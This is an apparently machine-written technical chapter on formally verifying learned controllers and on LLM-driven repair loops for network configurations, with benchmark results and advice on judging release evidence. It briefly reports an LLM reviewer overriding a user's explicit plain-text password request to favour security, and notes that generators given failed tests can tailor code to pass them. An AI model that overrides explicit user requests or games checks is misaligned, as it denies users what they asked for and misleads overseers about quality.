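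For the policy u = −ReLU(x − 1) with x between 0 and 2, bounding x and u separately puts the next state, x + u, between −1 and 2. With z = x − 1, the upper line gives ReLU(x − 1) ≤ 0.5x, so the next state is at least 0.5x and therefore nonnegative. The lower line with slope α = 1 gives ReLU(x − 1) ≥ x − 1, so the next state is at most 1. The resulting range, 0 to 1, is exact in this example. With α = 0, the upper limit would be 2, which is why newer versions of CROWN search for good slopes.

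In a network with many layers, the calculation starts at the output and works backward, replacing each layer with its linear bounds until only the input variables remain. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), this takes about as long as computing the network's gradient once. The same calculation can include the policy, the plant and the safety condition.

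Boxes also lose precision when the plant rotates a set of states. If a square is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box that holds it has twice the area. If a verifier draws a new box after each of eight such turns, the final box is 256 times as large as the original, although the true set is back where it started. This growth is called the *wrapping effect*. *Zonotopes*, shapes whose sides come in parallel pairs, avoid it here because a rotated square is still a zonotope. *Taylor models* handle curved motion by describing the set with a polynomial and adding an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

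A verifier can also split the starting set and calculate an interval for each part. In the first example, this puts the next state between 0.25 and 1 for starting states from 1 to 1.5, and between 0.5 and 1.25 for starting states from 1.5 to 2. Both ranges stay above 0.2, so two rough calculations establish the same result as one more precise calculation.

However, the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables. Dividing each of 12 variables into eight parts produces 8¹², or about 69 billion, pieces. The verifier α,β-CROWN therefore splits only the pieces it has not yet settled, usually along the variable with the largest estimated effect on the bound. Li and colleagues report that it can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It also searches for counterexamples, and returns "unknown" if it runs out of time.

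More precise shapes take longer to compute, and extra state variables reduce precision and increase computing time. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to ease this problem by also working backwards, dividing the work between the forward and backward calculations. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes early methods that combined network verifiers with existing plant verifiers and often had large over-approximation errors.

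### Certificates

Instead of following the reachable set, an engineer can look for a function that proves safety directly. A *barrier function* h draws a boundary between the states the system may visit and the unsafe ones. It must satisfy three conditions:

- h(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state;
- h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state;
- if h(x) ≥ 0, then h is also at least 0 at the next state.

For the policy that pulls the state towards 1, h(x) = x − 1 works. It is at least 0 for x from 1 to 2 and negative for x at or below 0.2. Its value at the next state is 0.5(x − 1), half its current value, so if h starts at 0 or above, it never becomes negative. The condition h(x) ≥ 0 is therefore an invariant, and the proof needs no horizon.

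A *Lyapunov function* V instead proves that the system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls by at least a fixed fraction at each step. Settling at the target does not make a system safe. Under the original policy, u = −0.5x, the function V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its value at every step while the state moves into the unsafe region. A Lyapunov function proves safety only if the set of states where V is below some value contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones.

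For complicated systems, the certificate is often a neural network too. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which a learning program trains the network to satisfy the conditions at sampled states and a verifier then checks them over the whole region. If the verifier finds a state that breaks a condition, that state is added to the training samples and the cycle repeats. Training on samples may produce a nearly correct certificate, but the certificate is proven only when it passes the verifier's final check.

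α,β-CROWN accepts only box-shaped regions, whereas level sets are usually curved. Li and colleagues therefore have it prove, for every state in a surrounding box, that either the state lies outside the level set or V falls and the next state stays in the box. Many other verifiers of certificates rely on general-purpose solvers, whose running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, as *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) explains.

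A safety certificate may not cover the learned policy. A *control barrier function* requires only that some permitted action would keep the system safe. This shows that a safe policy exists, but the learned policy may choose a different action. Such functions are more useful for correcting actions during operation, as described under monitoring below.

Failing to find a certificate proves nothing about the system's safety. Suppose an engineer tries V(x) = (x − 1)² as a safety certificate for the policy that pulls the state towards 1. Any sublevel set that includes the starting state 2, where V is 1, must also include the unsafe state 0.2, where V is 0.64. The attempt fails even though the system is safe, as h(x) = x − 1 proves. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) reports the same problem in experiments. Relaxing the third condition to cover several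 consecutive steps, as k-induction does for controller programs, yielded certificates where the ordinary conditions had yielded none.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers for learned controllers each year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on twelve benchmarks, all run on the same hardware. CORA uses a curved version of zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. immrax uses intervals and polytopes (flat-sided shapes) with CROWN's bounds.

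These are some of the results, with times in seconds. A dash means that Sasaki and colleagues list no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.1 | proved, 0.5 |
| Unicycle | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | – | proved, 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | proved, 67 | – | proved, 825 |
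| Aeroplane | refuted, 6.8 | refuted, 6.1 | – | refuted, 1.9 |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | – | unknown |
| Navigation, standard training | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | – | unknown |
| Navigation, robust training | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 33 | proved, 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |

Between them, the tools settled ten of the twelve benchmarks, although for an aircraft collision-avoidance system they considered only one of the pilot's possible accelerations at each step. No tool solved spacecraft docking, where the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. CORA's simulations of it looked stable, but its over-approximation grew too large for a proof. The other unsolved benchmark was a pole balanced on a cart. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds has 500 steps over which errors can build up. CORA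 completed the proof only after shrinking the range of each starting variable to 40 per cent of its original width.

The navigation results suggest that training can affect verification time as much as the choice of verifier. Both controllers steer the same simulated robot around an obstacle and have the same number of neurons. One was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times as fast as the other.

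The result also depends on how the model treats timing. In most of the benchmarks, the controller reads the state at intervals and holds its action until the next reading, but immrax assumes that the controller responds continuously. On a single pendulum, the other three tools proved that the controller met its specification, while immrax found a run that violated it. These results can both be correct because the tools analyzed different closed loops.

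### A closer look at the cruise-control proof

All four tools proved the cruise-control benchmark within about three seconds, but the claim they proved is narrow. A car follows another that suddenly brakes, and for the next five seconds the distance between them must stay at or above

10 + 1.4 × speed of the following car

with distances in metres and speed in metres a second. The controller is a network with five layers of 20 neurons. It receives five numbers, including the distance and the two cars' relative speed, and outputs an acceleration.

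The following car starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, and the lead car at 32 to 32.2. The initial gap is between 79 and 100 metres, at least 26 metres more than the rule's requirement of about 52. The lead car receives a braking command of 2 metres per second squared. The proof ends after five seconds, when the lead car is still travelling at about 23 metres per second. It does not cover a full stop, harder braking or a following car that starts at 25 metres per second. Before releasing the controller, an engineer would need many more such proofs to cover the rest of its operating range.

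The other benchmarks are also small. No controller has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only when the range of starting positions and speeds was narrowed to one hundredth of the width the benchmark specifies. Sasaki and colleagues reused the previous year's benchmarks. The set of solved cases hardly changed, but JuliaReach became faster, completing its double-pendulum proof in 14 minutes instead of 40.

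### CLIPPER

Some verifiers bound the network and the plant separately, which loses part of the connection between them. Others encode both in one large optimisation problem, which becomes too slow for big networks. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, which tries to avoid both problems by treating the plant's equations as extra layers of the network.

CLIPPER first encloses each nonlinear term in the equations between linear bounds. It can then carry linear bounds through the policy and the plant over several steps, which keeps later states linked to the initial state. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem, either by dividing the range of a state variable at any step, including the first, or by considering a neuron's on and off cases separately. It estimates which split would help most and repeats the process until it has proved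 every piece or found a counterexample.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 cases from the 2025 competition, after converting the plants from continuous motion to discrete steps. CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that held. It also computed reachable sets for the four cases whose specifications did not hold, which the researchers counted as solved. By that count, CLIPPER solved ten cases, CORA eight and immrax seven. CLIPPER took half a second on cruise control and CORA took a minute, but CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation cases. CLIPPER reports its sets as axis-aligned boxes, so it is subject to the wrapping effect when a vehicle turns.

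These comparisons may make CLIPPER look better than it is. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues had to modify it, and the modified version failed on the cruise-control case that the original proves in three seconds. Converting to discrete time also changed some of the answers. Three tools proved that the single pendulum stays within its limits in continuous time, but the specification does not hold in the discrete version. An engineer who simplifies a plant this way may therefore verify a system that behaves differently from the real one.

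CLIPPER did not split any neurons in these cases, because most of the imprecision came from the plant. On the unicycle benchmark, only seven of the network's 500 neurons could be either on or off in the first pass. Faster network verification alone would probably not have helped much.

### Policies that misjudge the state

The analysis so far assumes that the policy receives the true state, but in practice it receives an estimate. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes that the estimate is x + e, where x is the true state and the error e can take any value within a known bound. It looks for the states from which some sequence of errors leads to failure.

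Their method works backwards from the end of the run. Let l(x) be the distance from failure, with zero or less meaning that the system has failed. The value V(x, t) is the smallest distance that the worst possible errors can bring about between time t and the end. At the end, V equals l. For each earlier time, in a version with discrete steps,

V(x, t) = min( l(x), min over e of V(x′, t + 1) )

where x′ is the state that follows when the policy acts on x + e. The system is safe from x if V is still positive at the start of the run. When the policy is a neural network, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound the actions it could take for any permitted error, then assume the most harmful of them.

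Lin and colleagues give the example of an aircraft taxiing at five metres a second, which must stay within ten metres of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. They measured the network's errors on simulated images and set error bounds wide enough to cover a chosen share of them. The aircraft was provably safe with bounds that covered 99.68 per cent of the errors. At 99.7 per cent it was no longer safe, but other settings of the same controller kept it safe.

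Even with that coverage, an error can fall outside the bounds during a run because the aircraft takes many images. If it took ten a second and errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the 200 errors in 20 seconds fell outside the bounds would be 1 − 0.9968²⁰⁰, or about 47 per cent. One such error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer apply. The bounds also do not cover weather or runway markings that were absent from the test images.

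In a second example, a rover navigates in the dark while its position error grows. Lin and colleagues compared their method with 10,000 random-error simulations from each starting state. The simulations missed many unsafe states because random errors tend to cancel out, whereas the worst ones all push the same way. The researchers then calculated how long the rover could safely drive before switching on its lights.

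Lin and colleagues also compared their method with NNV, a verifier that follows sets of states. The region NNV marked as possibly unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the one their method marked. However, their method stores a value for every point on a grid. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points, and the quadrotor's 12 variables would need 10²⁴.

### What remains out of reach

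Camera images are much harder to handle than measurements such as distance and speed, and few studies deal with them directly, according to *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026). A verifier needs to know every image that could appear in a given state, and no equation gives that set. Researchers often replace the camera with a second neural network that generates images from the state and a few random inputs, as in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026). A proof then covers only the images that this network can generate. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that developers design the random inputs to make images varied, but verification needs the set of possible images to be small and physically realistic.

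Akinwande and colleagues tried CLIPPER on a camera-based emergency brake that other researchers had already studied. Those researchers had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Their simulations found collisions starting from 3,463 cells, and their verifier proved 2,669 safe, which left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these and left 2,752 undecided. A simple calculation of stopping distance, which assumed the weakest braking the controller could apply, was enough for 1,105 of the 1,116. Analysing the camera and controller networks settled only the other 11, so the experiment offers little evidence that CLIPPER can handle camera-based systems.

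Verifiers cannot handle large policies in a closed loop, for similar reasons. They can analyse some much larger networks in isolation, but in a closed loop they must repeat the analysis at every step, starting from a set of states that earlier steps have already enlarged.

Poorly known dynamics weaken the proof itself, because it covers only the model. An engineer can allow for some uncertainty by adding an unknown disturbance to the model. Suppose the policy pulls the state towards 1, but each step also adds an unknown amount between −w and w. The state then never falls below 1 − 2w, so the system avoids 0.2 as long as w is less than 0.4, which someone still has to show.

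Such limits are hard to establish for the underwater vehicle that Farrell and colleagues describe. It follows pipes by sonar through changing currents, and its engineers only partly know its dynamics. They recalculate reachable sets during the mission to account for this uncertainty. Another option is to derive the model from recorded data, as *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* does from a single run. This removes the need for known equations, but the data must be varied enough to show how the system behaves, and the check still scales poorly.

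### Statistical guarantees from simulation

When proof is infeasible, an engineer can still use simulation alone to estimate how often a policy fails. The number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables.

Suppose the engineer draws N independent runs at random from the conditions expected in operation, and none of them fails. If the true failure rate were ε or more, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. To keep this chance at or below δ, the engineer needs

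N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε), which is roughly ln(1/δ) / ε

For δ = 0.05, which corresponds to 95 per cent confidence, N is about 3/ε.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs without failure, 95% confidence | Runs without failure, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 6.9 million |

Increasing the confidence level adds far fewer runs than ruling out rarer failures does. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 with 95 per cent confidence, an engineer needs 299 runs if none fail, or 473 if the plan from the start was to tolerate one failure.

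The result is an average over the conditions the engineer sampled. If one run in 10,000 involves an icy road and the car always crashes on ice, 2,995 runs will probably include no ice. The claim that the car fails less than once in 1,000 runs would be true overall but not on icy roads. In the rover experiment, 10,000 runs from a given state without a collision would let the engineer be 95 per cent confident that random errors cause a collision from that state less than about 0.03 per cent of the time. A sequence of errors that causes a collision might still exist, and a fault in the camera could produce it. The simulator may also be wrong. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot for capturing space debris whose requirements seemed satisfied in simulation until tests on physical hardware revealed gaps.

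Policies are easy to generate, so an engineer may test many of them, which makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance. Suppose 20 policies each fail in one run out of 100 on average. Each has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. An engineer who releases the first policy to pass would then claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that its failure rate is below 1 per cent, which is false. Retraining a policy until it passes a fixed set of runs creates the same problem. To avoid this, the engineer can use one set of runs to choose a policy and a fresh set, used only once, to measure its failure rate.

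## Repairing or regenerating after a failed check

### Deciding what to change

Suppose a verifier finds a guest's packet that can reach a company's management hosts. The engineer first rules out a false alarm, then asks the owner whether the packet is unwanted. If the packet goes to port 443 of 10.9.0.50, where guests sign in to the Wi-Fi, the firewall is right and the specification is wrong. The owner, not the generator, should add an exception for the sign-in page to the specification.

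If guests should not be able to reach that host, the artefact is at fault. A patch suits a fault that the engineer can trace to one place, such as two rules in the wrong order, because it leaves most of the artefact unchanged. Regeneration is better when the counterexamples point to faults in many places or when the artefact reflects a misunderstanding of the task. Editing a line or two would not have fixed the gripper program that misread its sensor, because the whole sequence of steps depended on that signal.

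Sometimes the model of the controlled system needs correcting instead. *Verify, Augment, Improve* (Benecchi, Cardone and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital robot that uses a fast predictive model to adjust settings such as its speed. When an adjustment doesn't work, the system compares the model's prediction with the result from a detailed simulator. If the two disagree, it generates more training data for similar situations and retrains the model.

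When a verifier returns "unknown", it gives no counterexample, so the generator has nothing specific to fix. The engineer can give the verifier more time, split the problem into smaller cases or request an artefact that is easier to verify. Robust training made the navigation controller in the previous section easier to verify.

Keeping the old version is often the best choice if it still meets the constraints and the change can wait. In *ReForge* (2026), a language model revises the rules for choosing the quality of streamed video. In one run, only four of its 14 revisions passed the acceptance test, and the existing rules stayed in use after each of the others. A system without a suitable old version needs a prepared default. The mobile-network controller in *An LLM-Driven Traffic-Control xApp for Dynamic 5G RAN Intents* (2026) returns to a standard traffic queue whenever the generated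 configuration is invalid.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

In *counterexample-guided synthesis*, a synthesis tool proposes a candidate that handles every counterexample found so far. A verifier then tries to prove that the candidate meets the specification. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the synthesis tool proposes another candidate that handles that one too.

Suppose the tool has to choose the shut-off threshold for the water tank from the whole numbers between 80 and 99. It tries the highest first, because a higher threshold lets the tank hold more water.

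| Round | Threshold (cm) | Verifier's result | Thresholds ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | overflows with an accurate sensor and an inflow of 1 cm a second | 97 to 99 |
| 2 | 96 | overflows with a sensor that reads 1 cm low and an inflow of 2 cm a second | 92 to 96 |
| 3 | 91 | proved | – |

Water can flow for four seconds after the last reading below the threshold, because the next reading comes one second later and the valve then takes three seconds to shut. In the first counterexample, the level rises by 4 cm in that time, which rules out thresholds of 97 and above. In the second, the level starts up to 1 cm above the reading and rises by 8 cm, which rules out thresholds of 92 and above.

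Each counterexample eliminates at least the threshold that produced it, so a list of 20 thresholds takes at most 20 rounds. If all 20 are eliminated, no threshold on the list works. These guarantees require a finite list, a verifier that always reaches a verdict, and a tool that never proposes a threshold that fails a recorded counterexample. If the tool could also choose fractions, the counterexamples might rule out everything above 95, then above 93, then above 92, halving the distance to 91 each time. The loop could then run forever, even though every threshold up to 91 is safe.

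If a language model replaces the tool, the repair process is no longer guaranteed to terminate, because nothing forces the model's next answer to handle the earlier counterexamples. It might propose 98 after 96 has failed, or return to 99. A program can catch this by testing each answer against the recorded counterexamples before running the verifier, but it cannot make the model produce a better answer. If the model fails to find a solution, one may still exist. Using a model does not make the proof any less valid for an artefact that passes.

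### Verifier messages as prompts

In *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) tried this kind of loop with GPT-4 and called it *verified prompt programming*. In one task, GPT-4 translated a Cisco router's configuration into Juniper's language. In the other, it had to configure six routers so that a customer could reach several internet providers but the providers could not reach one another through the customer's network.

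Batfish first checked the syntax. Other checks then looked for differences in behaviour, such as Campion for the translation. A script used a template to turn each finding into a plain-English prompt, such as one telling GPT-4 that a link had a cost of 1 in the original but 0 in the translation. After each answer, the checks ran again on the whole configuration. In this design, a person takes over the task after too many failed attempts.

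To measure how much human work the loop saved, Mondal and colleagues defined

leverage = automatic prompts / human prompts

One translation run took 20 automatic prompts and two human prompts, a leverage (the ratio of automatic to human prompts) of 10. A run of the six-router task took 12 automatic prompts and two human prompts, a leverage of 6. Both tasks produced configurations that passed verification. The researchers had no access to the GPT-4 API, so they pasted the automatic prompts into ChatGPT by hand.

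High leverage can also indicate a poor loop. GPT-4 sometimes reintroduced errors it had already fixed, and each one needed another automatic prompt, which raised the leverage. The measure also counts all prompts equally, although people had to handle the faults that GPT-4 could not fix from the verifiers' messages.

One of those faults was in the six-router task. The central router was supposed to tag each route with the provider it came from, then drop routes with another provider's tag before announcing the rest. GPT-4 wrote a filter that dropped a route only if it carried all four of the other providers' tags. Each route carried one tag, so the filter dropped nothing. Batfish supplied a counterexample, which showed that the filter was wrong but not why, and GPT-4 corrected it only when a person told it to put each tag in a separate clause.

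When Mondal and colleagues gave GPT-4 the goal for the whole network and a packet that violated that goal, GPT-4 kept switching between incorrect strategies. It did better with a separate requirement for each router, because the verifier could then point to a particular filter. Meeting every local requirement does not guarantee that the network meets the overall goal, so the researchers finished by simulating the whole network in Batfish.

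### A language model as the verifier

In *Config But Verify! ReGeNet*, Zilberman, Krief and colleagues (2026) replaced the formal verifier with a second language-model agent. One agent edits the network's layout and configurations, and the other reviews the result until it approves. The reviewer can consider matters Batfish does not cover. In one example, a user asks for three new workstations but the switch has no free ports. The first agent proposes connecting them directly to a router, and the reviewer recommends adding a second switch.

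Zilberman and colleagues tested ReGeNet on ten exercises, and another language model scored the results out of 100. The review raised GPT-4.1-mini's average from 87.3 to 88.2, but about two-thirds of the gain came from one exercise. The average for o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did not change significantly (87.6 to 87.4). Nobody loaded the configurations onto a router or an emulator, so the scores reflect only the scoring model's judgment of their correctness.

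The review made some configurations worse. Zilberman and colleagues examined 32 cases in which the score fell and assigned each a main cause:

| Main cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The reviewer found a real problem but recommended a bad fix | 10 |
| The judge interpreted its scoring key differently for the two versions | 8 |
| The reviewer put stronger security ahead of the user's request | 6 |
| The reviewer objected to something that was correct | 5 |
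| The rewrite lost correct parts that the feedback did not concern | 3 |

In one case the user had explicitly asked for a plain-text password, and the reviewer's feedback led the other agent to store a hashed one. Hashing is usually wiser, but the device would then not match the user's request. A reviewer with such an objection should raise it with the user.

Formal verifiers also raise false alarms, and a generator may damage a correct artefact in response. But a formal verifier applies the same specification every time, and an engineer can replay its counterexample. ReGeNet's reviewer could be more useful for finding questions to ask the owner than for approving a release. Zilberman and colleagues themselves suggest combining it with a formal tool such as Batfish.

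### Verifier results as training rewards

*Turning LLM-Generated Network Configurations into Verified, Safe Updates with Artanis* (Network Intelligence Research Center, December 2025) explains that loops which send errors back as prompts often fail to converge. Artanis instead uses verification results to train the generator. A language model writes several versions of an update, and a verifier scores them for six kinds of problem, including routing loops, unreachable destinations and overloaded links.

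The training algorithm compares each version's score with the average for its group. If four versions score 2, 4, 4 and 6, the average is 4, so training makes versions like the last more likely and versions like the first less likely. Another term limits how much the model changes at once.

On networks of 100 nodes, Artanis had a policy violation rate of 9.7 per cent. According to the summary, this is much better than GPT-4o and a prompt-based loop, but it is far too high to release updates without a separate check. The verifier checked a 154-node network in 2.7 seconds, compared with 21 minutes for Batfish, but its accuracy is described only as above 90 per cent. If it passes some faulty configurations, training will reward the model for producing more of them. An engineer could use such a verifier for training and a sound one for the final check.

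### Repairing a learned controller with ReachECO

Repairing an artefact by prompting or training can also change parts that worked. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) introduced ReachECO, which confines the changes to chosen regions of a control policy. ReachECO works on policies that divide the possible states into a finite number of rectangular *cells* and take one fixed action in each.

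The repair may have to come several steps before the failure. For example, a car is 6 metres from a wall and moving at 3 metres per step. Each step of braking cuts its speed by 1 metre per step before the car moves, and reaching the wall counts as a collision. The policy brakes only when the wall is 4 metres away or less.

1. ReachECO follows the policy forward. The car coasts to 3 metres, brakes to 1 metre at speed 2, then brakes again and hits the wall.
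2. It tries other actions just before the collision. At 1 metre and speed 2, the car hits the wall whether it brakes or coasts, so ReachECO marks this state as lost.
3. It goes back a step. At 3 metres and speed 3, coasting hits the wall and braking leads to the lost state, so this state is lost too.
4. It goes back to the start. If the car brakes at 6 metres, it reaches 4 metres at speed 2. The policy's usual braking then stops it 3 metres from the wall.

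ReachECO therefore changes one action, replacing coasting with braking in the cell for 6 metres and speed 3. A method that checked only one step ahead would have changed the action just before the collision, when it was too late to prevent it.

The real algorithm follows boxes of states, using the reachability analysis described in the previous section, and also checks the motion between one decision and the next. Several boxes can fail, and their repairs may require different actions in the same cell. ReachECO therefore stores every safe alternative it finds for each failure. A solver then looks for one action per cell that satisfies all these constraints, preferring actions close to the original ones. If there is no such choice, ReachECO backtracks further from the conflicting failures to find earlier repairs. Once the solver succeeds, ReachECO adds a correction Δ to the action in each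 repaired cell q:

π′(x) = π(x) + Δ(q) if x is in a repaired cell q, and π′(x) = π(x) otherwise

It then resumes the forward analysis from the earliest step that the change could have affected.

### What Kresse and colleagues proved

Kresse and colleagues proved three results about ReachECO:

- *Soundness*: if ReachECO returns a policy, no run of the modelled plant from the given starting states becomes unsafe before the chosen horizon. If the reachable set has stopped growing, this holds for runs of any length.
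- *Termination*: ReachECO always stops, with either a repaired policy or the answer "unknown", provided that the cells, actions and horizon are finite and the solver finds a joint repair whenever one exists.
- *Relative completeness*: ReachECO finds a repair if some choice of actions passes the same over-approximate analysis, avoids every state marked as lost by the end, and uses only actions that the search considers.

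As in the tank example, termination depends on each new constraint excluding at least the policy that just failed. ReachECO may later discard some constraints to resolve a conflict, but it never discards one it has traced back to the starting states.

Kresse and colleagues used *differentiable weightless controllers*, which learn by gradient descent like neural networks but consist mainly of small lookup tables. Each repair adds a small piece to the controller's digital circuit. The results do not cover ordinary neural networks whose action varies continuously with the state. An answer of "unknown" does not mean that no safe policy exists.

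ReachECO produced a proof for every controller in the three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Controllers | Cells changed | Time for each controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 | 13 per cent on average | 19 seconds on average |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 | 0, 5 and 3,309 | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Car avoiding two obstacles | 1 | 39 | 42 seconds |

For cruise control behind a car moving at constant speed, the proofs cover runs of any length. The repairs also improved the controllers' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. With starting distances of up to 100 metres, searching 11 possible actions took too long, so ReachECO considered only full braking as a repair.

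Kresse and colleagues also gave ReachECO the exact set of states from which a collision is unavoidable, and compared it with retraining that used the same information. Both methods led to proofs of safety, but retraining changed the actions in 97 per cent of cells, while ReachECO changed them in 8 per cent. Another retraining method, which was given only the definition of a collision, never produced a controller that was safe in every simulation.

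No entry to the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition could verify spacecraft docking from every specified starting state. Kresse and colleagues used a larger set of starting states, but they trained their own controllers, whose cells make verification easier. Even the 3,309 changed cells made up less than 0.001% of the total.

The obstacle-avoiding car had completed 1,000 simulated runs safely before the verifier found a possible violation at the third step. The simulated runs almost never visited some of the repaired cells. They may have missed a rare danger, or the danger may have existed only in the over-approximation. In the second case, ReachECO changed a safe policy so that its safety could be proved, which did little harm here but could make another policy needlessly cautious.

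### How repair loops fail

Some loops fail through regressions. Cornetto measured these in network repairs, and GPT-4 reintroduced errors in experiments by Mondal and colleagues. One precaution is to keep the best version so far. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes a language model that writes the weights of a small policy network and revises them after a model checker finds a fault. If the latest network is worse than an earlier one, the next prompt includes the best network's weights so the model can return to them.

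A loop can also oscillate between two faults. Suppose guests must reach the sign-in page at 10.9.0.50 but no other management host, and a language model writes two rules:

1. permit guest traffic to 10.9.0.0/24 on port 443;
2. deny all guest traffic to 10.9.0.0/24.

The verifier finds that guests can open the web page of any management host. The model swaps the two rules, and guests can no longer sign in. If the next prompt mentions only the sign-in failure, the model may well swap them back. A prompt with both counterexamples shows that neither order works. The solution is to put the "permit" rule first but restrict it to 10.9.0.50.

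The most dangerous failure looks like success, because a loop that runs until something passes will also find the checker's blind spots. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 5 per cent of faulty ones. If half of the generator's programs are correct, about 5 per cent of those accepted will be faulty:

0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.048

If only one program in ten is correct, the share rises to 31 per cent with the same tests:

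0.9 × 0.05 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.31

This calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Feedback could make the result worse, since a generator given the failed tests can write code for those inputs. A sound verifier prevents this within its model, but a faulty candidate can still pass if a specification is missing, such as one that requires some traffic to get through. As with simulation runs for learned policies, engineers should test the final candidate on cases not used in the repair loop, and use new ones if it fails and goes back to the generator.

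### When to stop

An engineer should set the stopping rules before the loop starts, since it is tempting to allow one more attempt when the last one nearly passed. These rules cover the failures described above:

- Accept a candidate only if every specification has passed on that exact version.
- If a repair breaks a specification that held before, go back to the best earlier version and include both counterexamples in the next prompt.
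- Stop if a candidate repeats an earlier one, or if the same counterexample survives two attempts. A person should then look for the cause, as with the filter that needed all four tags.
- Set a limit on attempts and time. When the loop reaches it, keep the old version or use the default.
- If a complete search finds no solution, take the conflict to the owner, who may have to relax a constraint or change the plant.

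The right limit on repair attempts depends on how serious a mistake would be. SemaPLC stops if a check still fails after two repairs. Zilberman and colleagues suggest that a person might step in after a single rejection in a sensitive network, but only after several where speed matters more.

The engineer has to recheck every specification after each repair, because a small edit can have distant effects. To save time, they can first check the specification that failed and the recorded counterexamples, and reject a candidate as soon as one of them fails. A candidate that passes still needs the remaining checks. A tool may reuse earlier results only if it can prove that the repair did not affect them, as ReachECO does when it resumes from the earliest affected step. In the docking experiments, Kresse and colleagues used a faster method that could miss some affected steps, so they accepted a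 controller only after a complete pass from all the starting states required no further repairs.

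## Judging whether the evidence is enough to release

### What the label rests on

After a successful repair, the reviewer usually receives a summary showing that every specification passed and marking the artefact "verified". That label can mean very little. According to Symbolic Software (2026), a security firm, the documentation of a cryptographic library called libcrux listed one module as fully verified, but the build settings made the proof tool *admit* the module, which means accepting its claims without checking them. The firm also reports that the module's specification computed a different function from the one in the published standard, so even a finished proof would have shown that the code matched the wrong function. This is one side of a dispute, and the library's developers have published a response.

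A reviewer can question each thing the label depends on:

| Basis of the label | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Specification | Who confirmed it, and which faulty artefacts does it reject? |
| Model | What does it leave out, and has anyone compared its predictions with the real system? |
| Assumptions | Who checked each one, and can they all be true together? |
| Verifier | Did it finish every proof without skipping any, and what errors have people found in it? |
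| Translation | Will the device run exactly what the verifier analysed? |

The question about assumptions also applies to axioms built into the proof tool. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) describes a false axiom about certain processor instructions. A proof that relies on a false axiom establishes nothing, just like one that relies on contradictory assumptions.

The question about the model matters more now that language models can write proofs easily. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the difficult part of verification is now choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. In *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, Crichton (2026) gives the example of TLA+, a language for modelling systems. An engineer can use it to prove that a protocol is correct, but not to check that a program implements the protocol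 correctly.

Testing can find bugs in parts of a system that a proof does not cover. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports tests of a program verified in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. The 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the application's own code, but they found two bugs in parts the proofs did not cover, including the runtime software the program depended on.

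### How verifiers go wrong

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. For example, Linux can run small programs, called eBPF programs, inside its kernel (the core of the operating system) for jobs such as filtering packets. A verifier in the kernel checks each program before it can run. If the verifier calculates that a variable lies between 0 and 7 when it can also be 8, it will accept a program that uses the variable to index an eight-item array. That program can then read past the end of the array, which an attacker might exploit.

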